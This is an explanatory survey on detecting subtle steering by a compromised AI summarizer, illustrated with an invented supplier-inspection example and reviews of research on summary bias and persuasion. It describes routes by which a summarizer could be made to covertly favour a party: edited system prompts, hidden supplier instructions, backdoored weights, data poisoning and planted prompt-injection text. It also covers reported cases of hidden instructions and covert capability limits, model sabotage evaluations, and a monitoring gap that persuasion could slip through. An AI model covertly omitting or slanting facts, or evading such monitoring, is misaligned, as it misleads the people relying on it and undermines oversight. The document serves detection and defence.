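# Detecting subtle steering by a compromised AI summarizer inside an organization

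## What steering by a summarizer is and how it could arise

A summarizer condenses an organization's documents for its staff. It consists of a language model, the model's instructions, and the software around it. The software collects the documents (audit notes, supplier reports, minutes, emails) and sends each one to the model with standing instructions that readers don't normally see. The model returns a shorter text, which the software shows to an analyst or a manager, who may never open the original.

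A compromised summarizer can mislead its readers without producing a false sentence. Suppose a document contains 40 facts and the summary has room for 8. There are 76,904,685 ways to choose those 8 facts. Most would make a bad summary, but if a careful editor would accept even one in a thousand, there are about 77,000 acceptable selections, and each can be ordered and worded in different ways. Two competent people who summarize the same report will rarely pick the same eight facts, and neither has done anything wrong. Someone who wants the summaries to favour one party can therefore repeatedly choose acceptable selections that favour it.

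*Steering* is a systematic bias toward one party or outcome in what summaries include or how they word it. A *compromised summarizer* favours an undisclosed interest, either because someone altered it to do so or because it came to do so through training. No known study has tested how to detect one inside a working organization, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

### Four forms on one source

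Here is an invented note, by a buyer's own quality team, on an invented firm:

> Inspectors rejected 4 of 200 Harrow valves for hairline cracks in March; the contract allows 3. Harrow blames a new furnace, which it says it has repaired. Our engineers have not yet tested valves made since the repair. Harrow delivered 96% of its orders on time and will hold its price until June.

A fair summary might read: "Harrow exceeded the contract's defect limit in March, with 4 cracked valves in 200 when 3 were allowed. It reports a repair, which our engineers have not tested. It delivered 96% of orders on time and holds its price until June." Each version below changes one thing.

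| Change | Altered summary | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped fact | "Inspectors found cracks in 4 of 200 Harrow valves in March. Harrow reports a repair, which our engineers have not tested. It delivered 96% of orders on time and holds its price until June." | The contract limit has gone, so a breach looks like an ordinary 2% defect rate. |
| Lost caveat | "Harrow exceeded the contract's defect limit in March, with 4 cracked valves in 200 against 3 allowed. It reports a repair. It delivered 96% of orders on time and holds its price until June." | The problem sounds closed, though nobody on the buyer's side has checked. |
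| Changed order | "Harrow delivered 96% of orders on time and holds its price until June. It exceeded the contract's defect limit in March, with 4 cracked valves in 200 against 3 allowed. It reports a repair, which our engineers have not tested." | A reader who skims the first line gets only good news. |
| Changed tone | "Harrow narrowly missed the contract's defect limit in March, with just 4 cracked valves in 200 against 3 allowed. It already reports a repair, which our engineers have yet to confirm. It delivered a solid 96% of orders on time and holds its price until June." | Every fact survives, and the breach sounds trivial. |

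The first two versions contain an *omission*, meaning that the summary leaves out a fact from the source that matters to the reader's decision. The last two contain *slant*, a tilt in tone, order, emphasis or hedging that leaves the stated facts correct. The boundary between the two is a little unclear. The missing test result counts as an omission because a buyer could act on it. Changing "Harrow says it has repaired the furnace" to "Harrow has apparently repaired the furnace" would only change the hedging, which is slant.

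An honest summarizer could produce any of the four, especially under a tight word limit, because summaries sometimes omit contract limits or put good news first. It would be steering if the summaries repeatedly omitted the contract limits for Harrow's breaches but included them for its competitors' breaches. A reader can't detect that pattern from one summary and one source.

### The running example and the terms

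At a hypothetical company, purchasing staff read summaries of 1,000 supplier documents a week. They care most about adverse facts, such as defects, late deliveries, fines and lawsuits. *Coverage* is the share of a chosen set of source facts that a summary keeps. The summarizer's coverage of adverse facts is 70% for most suppliers but 63% for one favoured supplier. The week's documents contain 50 adverse facts about that supplier.

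On average, an untampered summarizer would include 35 of those 50 facts, while the compromised one includes 31.5. The steering therefore removes 3.5 facts a week, or about 180 a year.

The *baseline* is the rate of omission and slant to expect from an untampered summarizer on the same documents. The 70% figure puts the baseline for omission at 30%. An investigator who finds 18 missing facts about the favoured supplier can conclude little without knowing that 15 would have been missing anyway.

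*Amplitude* is how far an affected summary is tilted compared with an untampered one, here 7 percentage points of coverage. *Prevalence* is the share of all summaries that are steered. If each adverse fact appears once, the 50 facts sit in at most 50 of the thousand documents, so prevalence in the example cannot exceed 5%. A reader could find the effect in even fewer summaries. The steering removes 3.5 extra facts a week, so on average only three or four summaries in the thousand leave out something that an untampered summarizer would have kept.

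The same 3.5 facts could also go at a stroke. A summarizer that dropped everything adverse from a single report containing five such facts would do equal damage by this count, since an honest summary would have kept 3.5 of the five on average. But anyone who opened that report would notice. The 7-point tilt gives them nothing to notice, and this is why low amplitude spread over many documents is the hard case. (The count treats all facts as equal, which flatters the defender. A tilt that fell only on the facts able to sink a contract would do far more harm at the same amplitude.)

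The *beneficiary* is the person, firm, policy or outcome that the steering favours, such as the supplier, or perhaps a purchasing manager who takes commissions from it. The *trigger* is the feature of the input, such as a name or topic, that switches the steering on. The trigger and the beneficiary can be different. If a summarizer dwells on every complaint about a rival, the trigger is the rival's name and the beneficiary is the favoured supplier.

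Any check on a summarizer can produce a *false alarm*, which flags a summary or summarizer that nobody has tampered with, or a *miss*, which lets a steered one through. A more sensitive check usually produces fewer misses but more false alarms. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. The lower it is, the more of their follow-up time staff waste on false alarms.

### Routes to compromise

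The easiest way to bias a summarizer is through its system prompt, the hidden plain-text instructions that the software sends to the model ahead of every document. Adding one line, such as "keep remarks about Harrow brief", may be enough. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, only permission to edit a configuration file, so an employee, a contractor or an intruder could do it. An AI agent might be able to do it too. The February edition of *Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic's periodic assessment of the dangers its Claude models pose, includes among its examples of sabotage a model that injects a malicious system prompt into a widely used internal tool.

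The model's supplier can also steer the summaries. An organization that rents a model over the internet sees only the text it sends and the text it gets back. The supplier can add hidden instructions or send certain topics to a different model, and the customer's own files will show no change.

Someone with access to the model itself can alter its weights, the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. They could train the model a little further on summaries that treat one firm leniently, then replace the old file with the new one under the same name. An auditor can't read a file of weights as text, the way they could read a system prompt. Researchers have deliberately built such models, including "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a trigger appears, and models with a secret loyalty to one party.

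An attacker can get the same result without touching the model by planting poisoned examples where its developer will collect training data. Model spinning, a training attack on summarizers and other systems, produces a chosen attitude in the output whenever a chosen name appears. Anthropic runs automatic filters over much but not all of its training data, and expects these filters and its manual spot checks to catch most attempts to insert egregiously harmful material or large amounts of suspicious material. A small batch of bland summaries, each omitting one complaint, would fit neither description. Anthropic, as quoted by NDTV, expects backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on) to be "especially difficult to catch" when they come from intentional data poisoning.

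The remaining route is accidental, since training can leave a model with a goal or preference that nobody chose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe simulations in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened later. Labelling a transcript is similar to summarizing it, since both replace a long record with a short verdict that other people rely on. But these were high-stakes experimental scenarios, and they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary office work. Anthropic's February report describes a milder tendency. In automated tests, the company's models tended to show a more positive view of Anthropic and its leadership than of rival developers. Anthropic calls the observation anecdotal and says it falls short of a propensity to sabotage. Even so, a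 summarizer with that leaning could favour Anthropic when summarizing a comparison of AI suppliers.

All of these differ from prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a document to mislead an honest summarizer, for example a line in white type telling any AI reader to call the supplier reliable. The fault is then in the document, where an investigator can find it, and it mostly affects that document's own summary. The attacker must also be able to get the text into the source. A compromised summarizer can tilt its summaries of documents by anyone, including the favoured supplier's harshest critics. The difference also matters for detection, because a second, honest model might be misled by the same planted line and appear to confirm the tilted summary.

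### Two real cases of undisclosed shaping

In the following two cases, companies with many customers used two of the routes, although neither case involved an organization's internal summarizer.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune that one paragraph of the card revealed that the model would give weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. When a question touched on cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's safeguards passed it to a less powerful model and notified the user, but the AI-development safeguard was "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect roughly 0.03%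 of traffic. At that rate, the purchasing department in the running example would receive one affected summary about every three weeks.

Anthropic gave two reasons. In the system card, it argued that enforcement through safeguards avoided accelerating the actors most willing to break its terms. In a later statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company added that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which had let it ship quickly with very few false positives.

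Critics objected that a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't. Of the critics Goldman quoted, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI came closest to saying who benefited. He said Anthropic was using its top model for its own frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried the same. Anthropic backed down by the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson said, and flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic noted in the revised system card's change log that these safeguards no longer differ in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards.

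The Fable 5 safeguard lowered the quality of help but did not slant the content, so it was not steering in the full sense. Like steering, though, it was triggered by topic, occurred very rarely, and produced output that a user could easily mistake for ordinary poor performance.

The other case is closer to summarizing. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to display its hidden instructions while it answered questions about who spreads misinformation. One line instructed it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Under that instruction, a chatbot that searches the web and condenses what it finds will leave out a particular kind of unfavorable fact about two named people. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line, said an employee had added it without asking for approval, and said the company had reversed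 it. He also pointed out that xAI deliberately kept its system prompts visible.

Both cases came to light because somebody read a document, a system card in one and a system prompt in the other. Nobody inferred either from statistics on the outputs. This is only weak evidence against statistical detection, because Fable 5's users had the system card from the first day and hardly needed statistics. But the known cases all come from routes that leave readable text. A tilt in the weights would leave none, and we can't tell from these two cases how many such tilts have gone unnoticed.

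### Decision sabotage in Anthropic's risk reports

The closest match to this problem in the developers' own published assessments is a pathway to harm that Anthropic's February report calls "decision sabotage within major governments". In this pathway, a model that can significantly shape the information and ideas reaching important decision-makers uses that opportunity to influence government actions in favour of its own powers or other idiosyncratic interests. Anthropic believes that governments account for a large majority of the sabotage risk from use outside the leading AI developers.

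Anthropic rates each pathway by how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the misbehaviour would be. It rates decision sabotage "high frequency" and "moderate complexity" because the model would need to make strategic choices about what to show to whom, across many interactions with decision-makers and their advisers, without making the sabotage obvious. The company also lists three mitigating factors.

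Anthropic considers the model's lack of any consistent propensity a strong reason to think the risk is low. Its alignment tests found no coherent hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6, the model under assessment, and it finds this largely sufficient to rule out the risk because the pathway requires frequent action in many contexts. It considers restricted use a moderate reason because governments adopt new technology cautiously. It considers monitoring a weak reason because it sees little of what its customers do, though it thinks an operator would have a fairly good chance of spotting trouble in the model's visible reasoning or in "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations".

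The first factor is a good argument against a model that pursues its own ends everywhere, but a much weaker one against a backdoor with a narrow trigger, as Anthropic concedes. The company had seen no successful attack of that kind and thought one unlikely to succeed, but said its limited view of government use made it harder to test realistically enough to be confident of catching one. The monitoring argument fits the running example badly, because a summary that wrongly omits one late delivery contains no recommendation, clumsy or otherwise. Anthropic lists restricted use among the assumptions that could fail. Its assessment would be called into doubt by credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relies on any language model in a way that could heavily influence high-stakes decisions.

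The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still includes this pathway, now called "Undermining decisions within major governments". The company now claims that catastrophic harm from use outside Anthropic is unlikely compared with harm from use inside it, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the reasoning is that outside organizations use the models less, and more conservatively. Anthropic also raised its overall rating for this family of risks from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, a reason unrelated to summaries or governments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes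 (2026) assessed the argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and added no data on government use.

The August edition separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, which is its most relevant claim for a compromised summarizer. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic argues that an attacker would struggle to get a capable backdoor past its checks and that hardly anyone has a motive to engineer a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, answers in *Anthropic Risk Report* that people can plant a flaw for one purpose and cause something much worse. In the running example, a supplier who wants a contract renewed has an ordinary commercial motive to tilt the buyer's summaries, and the tilt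 would serve that motive without causing anything worse. Anthropic's low rating does not cover that case because its assessment is confined to catastrophic harm.

Mowshowitz also identifies a gap in how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of the models. By his reading, the company exempts any step in which the model makes no tool call (does not operate other software), on the theory that such a step cannot be dangerous. He objects that a model trying to persuade its user would then presumably escape review. The same would apply to a summarizer that receives a document and returns a paragraph, since it makes no tool calls.

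## How far ordinary summaries already depart from their sources

Summarizers that nobody has tampered with also omit facts, lose caveats and change tone. These faults are common and many lean in a consistent direction, which makes steering harder to notice. Someone who checks summaries for departures from the source will mostly find ordinary ones. Researchers have measured such departures in summaries of product reviews, news, scientific papers and customer calls, though not of an organization's internal files. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so the patterns are a better guide than the exact percentages.

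### Changed tone and emphasis

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama models, Phi-3-mini, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed. That happened in 26.42% of summaries, averaged over the six models and both kinds of text. (In a separate test, on fact-checking, the models failed on 60.33% of questions about news from after their training.)

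Most of the changes shifted a review into or out of neutral. For the four models with a published breakdown, at most 2.2% of review summaries turned a negative review positive, and at most 1.8% did the reverse. Adding up Alessa and colleagues' figures, GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of reviews sound better and 8.1% sound worse, while Phi-3-mini made 10.7% sound better and 23.8% sound worse. Over thousands of reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo's errors would nearly cancel out, but Phi-3-mini's would make the products look worse overall.

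The labels are crude. GPT-4o-mini matched the reviewers' own star ratings on 92% of 500 test reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and, independently, 8% of summaries, the labels would differ about 15% of the time even where the tone had not changed. GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models scored close to that on reviews, between 14.5% and 16.0%. Labelling errors probably cause less of the difference than this estimate suggests, because a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is also hard to label, but some of the 26.42% must be measurement error. The labels also miss many changes in emphasis. "Exceeded the defect limit" and "narrowly missed the defect limit" would probably both count as negative, so the slanted Harrow summary could pass as unchanged.

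To measure emphasis, the researchers cut each source into thirds and used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to score how closely the summary resembled each third. They counted a summary as giving undue weight to the start if the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third, on a scale that runs up to 1. This happened in 10.12% of summaries. They chose the threshold as a rule of thumb, and the measure ignores the final third. In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues argue that earlier studies of position relied on matching strings of words, which fails when a summary rephrases its source. Embeddings avoid that problem, but comparing whole thirds only roughly shows which facts the summary kept.

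A reviewer of the paper objected that highlighting some parts of a text may be reasonable editorial judgment, and that nobody can say whether the models did worse than people without human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study doesn't settle this, but argued that every part of an interview is equally valid. The editor handling the paper answered that summarizing would then be pointless, which is the stronger argument. The missing comparison matters less for detecting steering, because an investigator needs to know how an untampered summarizer behaves, whether or not a human would do better.

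The researchers also tested whether a change of framing affects readers. They had 70 people read either original reviews, which were neutral or negative, or model summaries that had made them positive. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for readers of the originals. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. The summaries also raised the price people would pay by 4.5%. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes. Only about 4% of review summaries from the four models with a breakdown shifted from neutral or negative to positive. The experiment therefore shows that a complete change of tone can affect whether people say they would buy a product, but it did not test the effect of subtler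 shifts.

### Lost qualifiers

The missing caveat in the Harrow example has a close parallel in summaries of science. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries, written by ten models, of 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for claims broader than the original's, which could arise when a summary dropped a quantity or a limit on who was studied, restated a past result as a general truth in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that certain weekly doses of dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

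When the models' summaries changed the scope of a conclusion, they almost always broadened it. Given a plain request to summarize 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 and narrowed those of 3. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad claims. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times the experts' odds. Journal Watch is a demanding comparison because its authors are specialists writing for specialists, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

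Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad claim to 1.9 times those under the plain request. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained broad claims. DeepSeek's summaries contained them in 46 cases under the plain request and 87 under the accuracy request, while for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the number fell from 31 to 24. An organization that adds a line about accuracy to its system prompt could therefore greatly change how often its summaries contain broad claims, and whether they become more or less common depends on the model.

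Some of these broadened claims would be harmless. The researchers counted a change of tense as broadening and did not judge whether the evidence supported the wider claim. But lost qualifiers rarely affect all parties equally. A summarizer that drops "our engineers have not yet tested valves made since the repair" for one supplier will drop similar caveats about any other, and the supplier with the most unverified repairs will gain most.

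### Politics, customer calls and company filings

At a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, presented a test of political slant. They collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ issues in the United States. Four models, LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM-2, wrote a neutral, a pro-Democratic and a pro-Republican summary of each. The researchers then measured how well a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, could tell the neutral summaries from each partisan set:

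*P* = diff(Democratic, neutral) − diff(Republican, neutral)

Here *diff* is the classifier's success rate. A negative *P* means the neutral summaries were harder to tell from the Democratic ones. *P* was negative for every model on every topic, and reached −9.49% for one model on guns. One supposedly neutral summary of an article about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico referred to "the urgent need for gun control".

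That example is damning, but the index is open to doubt because it doesn't compare summaries with their sources. A model whose neutral summaries were exactly in the middle would still get a negative score if it wrote especially strident Republican summaries on request. Matched prompts that change only the political side avoid this problem.

The BlindSpot study comes closest to an organization's daily records. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) had 20 models summarize 2,500 real calls to customer-service centres, and compared the calls with the summaries on 15 features. GPT-4o labelled each speaker's turn in the call and each claim in the summary for most features, such as sentiment, topic and urgency. The researchers computed the others, such as position. For each feature, they took the difference between each label's share of the call's turns and its share of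 the summary's claims. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the *fidelity gap*, which is zero when the shares match. If 20% of a call's turns are negative, 70% neutral and 10% positive, and the summary's claims split 50/40/10, the gap is ½(0.3 + 0.3 + 0) = 0.3.

The average gap for sentiment was 0.193, and all 20 models overrepresented negative sentiment and the early part of the call while underrepresenting rapport-building and instructions. BlindSpot measures coverage by counting the categories that appear in the summary at least once, which is more lenient than counting facts. Even so, summaries kept only 53.67% of the kinds of specific detail in the call, such as case numbers and product names. A gap is not necessarily a fault, since a good summary should leave out most of the small talk, and the researchers did not measure harm.

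Their results also give reason not to trust a summarizer just because it scores well on quality. When they gave nine models new instructions aimed at the biases they had found, coverage rose by 3.59 percentage points on average, but the overall quality score, assigned by a model, fell by 0.28 on a five-point scale. Claude 4 Sonnet's coverage rose by 5.87 points, close to the 7-point tilt in the running example, though the two figures measure different kinds of coverage.

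Research on company filings distinguishes omission from *injection*, meaning content in the summary that did not come from the source. The line about gun control is an injection. In *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, LeCompte describes the July 2026 revision of *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, by Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal. That paper examines how often each error occurs and how it affects summaries, using four models on the risk disclosures and earnings calls of S&P 500 firms from 2005 to 2024. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) warns that compressing financial material can alter the investment judgment that the source supports. Injection is more awkward than omission for a purchasing department, because a model may have learned a famous supplier's reputation in training that could affect its summary of a bad audit, and a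 check that only looks for missing facts would miss this.

### What a baseline has to hold fixed

Error rates for AI summaries vary widely with conditions unrelated to tampering, so no single rate can serve as a baseline.

| Condition | Variation without any known tampering |
|---|---|
| Model version | On the same medical abstracts, with a plain request, summaries with broad claims outnumbered abstracts with them by 69 in 100 for Llama 3.3 and 21 for ChatGPT-4.5; Claude 2 had one fewer than the abstracts (Peters and Chin-Yee). |
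| Settings | Cutting the randomness setting, called temperature, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76% (Peters and Chin-Yee). |
| Document type | GPT-3.5-turbo changed the framing of 16.0% of reviews and 24.8% of interviews (Alessa and colleagues). |
| Length | Models that compressed calls more had larger fidelity gaps, with a correlation of 0.72 (Mayilvaghanan and colleagues). |
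| Topic | The average political index ran from −2.05% on LGBTQ+ issues to −3.63% on guns (Vijay and colleagues). |

The evidence on length is weaker than the correlation suggests, because it compares different models, and those that wrote the shortest summaries may have differed in other ways too. Still, a summary with less room has to omit more facts, and those omissions alone can look convincingly like steering when there is none.

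Even without steering, a summarizer could produce the whole 7-point gap in the running example, where coverage of adverse facts is 70% for most suppliers and 63% for the favoured one. Suppose it keeps 72% of adverse facts from short delivery notes and 60% from long audits, whoever the supplier is. If most suppliers have five-sixths of their adverse facts in short notes, their overall coverage is 70%. If the other supplier has only a quarter of its adverse facts in short notes, because it makes complicated parts and is audited more, its coverage is 0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 60% = 63%. Comparing notes with notes and audits with audits would remove the gap.

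A week of summaries contains too little data to hold document type, length and topic fixed at once. The favoured supplier has 50 adverse facts a week. Three document types, three lengths and four topics make 36 combinations, so the average combination would contain fewer than two of those facts. An investigator has to group similar documents together or wait for months of summaries.

Controlling for the wrong variable can also hide the steering. If the investigator calculates each supplier's "normal" rate from the summarizer's own past output, the favoured supplier's 63% will count as normal. Calculating a separate rate for each topic causes the same problem when the topic triggers the steering. The baseline for a suspect topic therefore has to come from another source, such as human summaries of the same documents or a version of the model that the organization has good reason to trust.

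### Consistent tilts without tampering

Even a good baseline won't settle whether anyone is to blame, because a bias that nobody intended can also favour the same party week after week. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, assembled 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one in favour, one neutral and one against. Ma gave each set to Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six orders and asked for a neutral overview. On one of three similarity measures, the overviews were more similar to whichever article came first, regardless of its stance.

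If the purchasing department's software always places the supplier's reply ahead of the inspector's report, every supplier gets a small advantage over the inspectors. If the software also sorts files by supplier name, a firm called Apex gets a small advantage over one called Harrow in any summary that compares them. With enough summaries, a statistician could confirm that bias beyond reasonable doubt, even though it was an accidental result of alphabetical order. The more positive view of Anthropic that the company noticed in its own models may be similarly accidental.

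A confirmed tilt is therefore a reason to look for its cause, and innocent explanations can usually be tested. If the tilt comes from alphabetical file order, reversing the order should shift the advantage from Apex to Harrow. If Apex keeps the advantage, file order isn't the explanation. Even an innocent explanation for the model's behavior doesn't rule out deliberate steering by a person, because an insider who knows that one of several uncompromised models favors Apex can recommend that the company buy that model.

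## Whether small slants change decisions

How small a slant an audit must detect depends on how much damage a small slant can do. In the running example, steering hides 7 more of every 100 adverse facts, and an audit would need to catch that only if it sometimes changed what a buyer did. No known experiment has given people summaries with a slant this small and recorded their decisions. The closest work on summaries used models as the readers, and most experiments on people used much heavier slants or a chatbot that could argue with them.

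### How often a summary changes the decision

Lee and colleagues tested whether summaries of financial documents led to the same investment judgment as the originals. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings calls, all from S&P 100 companies. Models compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. Another model then read either the original or the summary and estimated the probabilities that the company's shares would lose more than 5% over the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or end up in between. The researchers averaged three readings and took the most probable outcome as the decision.

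The *decision-flip rate* is the share of documents for which the summary leads to a different decision from the original. *Total variation distance* measures how far the probabilities moved, whether or not the decision changed. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, the same calculation as BlindSpot's fidelity gap. Here are two invented filings:

| Filing | Text | Loss | In between | Gain | Distance | Flip? |
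|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | | |
| A | Summary | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Yes |
| B | Original | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | | |
| B | Summary | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | No |

For filing A, the distance is ½(0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.10. Filing B's probabilities moved further, but its original was so clearly positive that the decision stayed the same. Only filing A's decision changed, so the flip rate for the pair is 50%.

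With GPT-5.4-mini as the summarizer and a plain prompt, the decision flipped for 31.5% of the filings. A model can also answer differently when it rereads the same text. Rereading the original flipped 7.0% of decisions, so the summaries account for roughly 24 of the 31.5 points. The average distance rose from 0.050 on rereading to 0.153. For earnings calls, the flip rate was 24.9%, against 5.7% on rereading. Longer summaries helped somewhat, but even at 40 bullet points the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate.

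Nobody had tampered with these summarizers, yet each changed 31 decisions in a hundred. If a compromised summarizer changed one more, the difference would be hard to notice. The summarizers also differed from each other. Some made the decision model more pessimistic about a company and others made it more optimistic. On average, two summarizers led to the same decision for only about three documents in four.

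To see what the summaries had left out, Lee and colleagues split each filing into single facts and labelled each one as headline, context or boilerplate. Context facts are the caveats, comparisons and offsetting details that help a reader interpret a headline fact. They made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. The researchers then added the missing context facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. This restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16–19%, so the kind of fact mattered as well as the extra length. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, at 33% against 19–27%. Most decisions stayed flipped even with the context facts added, so missing context can explain only part of the flips.

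One of their cases looks much like the Harrow note. On an earnings call, managers at the arms maker Lockheed Martin said they could not yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system. They also warned that they could not rule out further trouble on older programmes. One summary described munitions and Golden Dome as "the main new upside" and left out the warning, and the decision model predicted a gain. Another summary kept both qualifications, and the model gave the same middling verdict as it did with the full transcript.

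Lee and colleagues tested a procedure in which two models each summarize the document, under instructions to keep the context that gives each point its meaning. An AI agent then finds where the summaries disagree, searches the source for the relevant passages, and picks the summary that overstates less. The agent may not edit either summary, because in early trials editing tended to lose the context again. The procedure cut the flip rate for filings from 31.5% to 19.5%. The new instructions alone, with one model and no checking, cut it to 21.2%. The difference between the two results was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking for context.

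A flip departs from the source but isn't always a mistake. In a commercial forecasting product, forecasts based on the checked summaries matched later share returns 8.3% better than forecasts based on the full documents, while forecasts based on plain summaries did worse than either. A larger limitation is that the main experiment used models as decision-makers and told them to ignore everything they knew about the company. A human analyst who remembered last year's losses might supply the caveat that the summary left out.

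### Steering people openly and quietly

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) includes an early experiment with people, called human decision sabotage. Participants made fictional business decisions that depended on more material than they could absorb without a model's help. Some used a model that Anthropic had told to push them, more or less aggressively, toward the wrong decision without appearing suspicious. Others used a control model that did not try to influence them. Participants also rated how suspicious the model's behaviour seemed.

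The most aggressive model made people less likely to decide correctly, but it also made them more suspicious, and many noticed the attempt or discovered it when they checked the model's work. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect on decisions, but the experiment was small and could easily have missed a modest one. Anthropic also observed that some participants accepted the advice without scepticism, and thought apathy or excessive trust might explain their mistakes better than any skill on the model's part. Both are probably present in an office where people read summaries to save time. Anthropic ran these evaluations on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since superseded, and is not known to have published a repetition with newer models.

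Later work by others found that quiet steering can succeed, at least when people don't much care about the choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book to receive. People who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top chose one 22.4% of the time, barely above chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, the figure was 61.2%. With a chatbot also instructed to hide its intent, it was 40.7%, and only 14.6% of those users reported noticing any bias. Hiding the intent therefore removed about half of the steering's effect, but what remained was still substantial. The stakes were very low, though, and in every version of the experiment most people gave up their book when offered a dollar instead.

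*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 233 people on more consequential, though hypothetical, choices. In financial scenarios, an assistant with a hidden goal moved people to a harmful option about 60% of the time. The paper gives two figures for a neutral assistant, 28% and 36%. Adding psychological tactics to the hidden goal made little difference to how often people chose badly.

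These assistants could all answer objections, which a summary can't do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives some idea of how much that matters. Some of its 10,101 participants talked with a covertly partisan model, and others read one-sided information cards. On investments, the conversations changed more minds than the cards and led more people to stake money. On health supplements, a model with a covert goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics did less than the cards to strengthen a belief people already leaned toward. The study had no group with balanced cards, so its results don't show how far one-sided text moves people by itself.

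Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health topics. Summaries that stressed only benefits or only harms shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no summary, and had weaker effects on what people intended to do. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people judge products from Amazon's AI summaries and customers' reviews. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first. Reading the reviews afterwards could displace that first impression, but a manager who never opens the original document doesn't get that correction. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them, so asking staff whether a summary swayed them is a poor test.

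The Xu and Wang studies used far heavier slants than the Harrow examples. Xu's summaries each gave one side of an argument, and Wang's team made negative summaries by reversing point after point of a positive one. The purchase experiment by Alessa and colleagues also used far heavier slants. Together, the three studies show that a summary can influence people, but not how small a slant would be enough.

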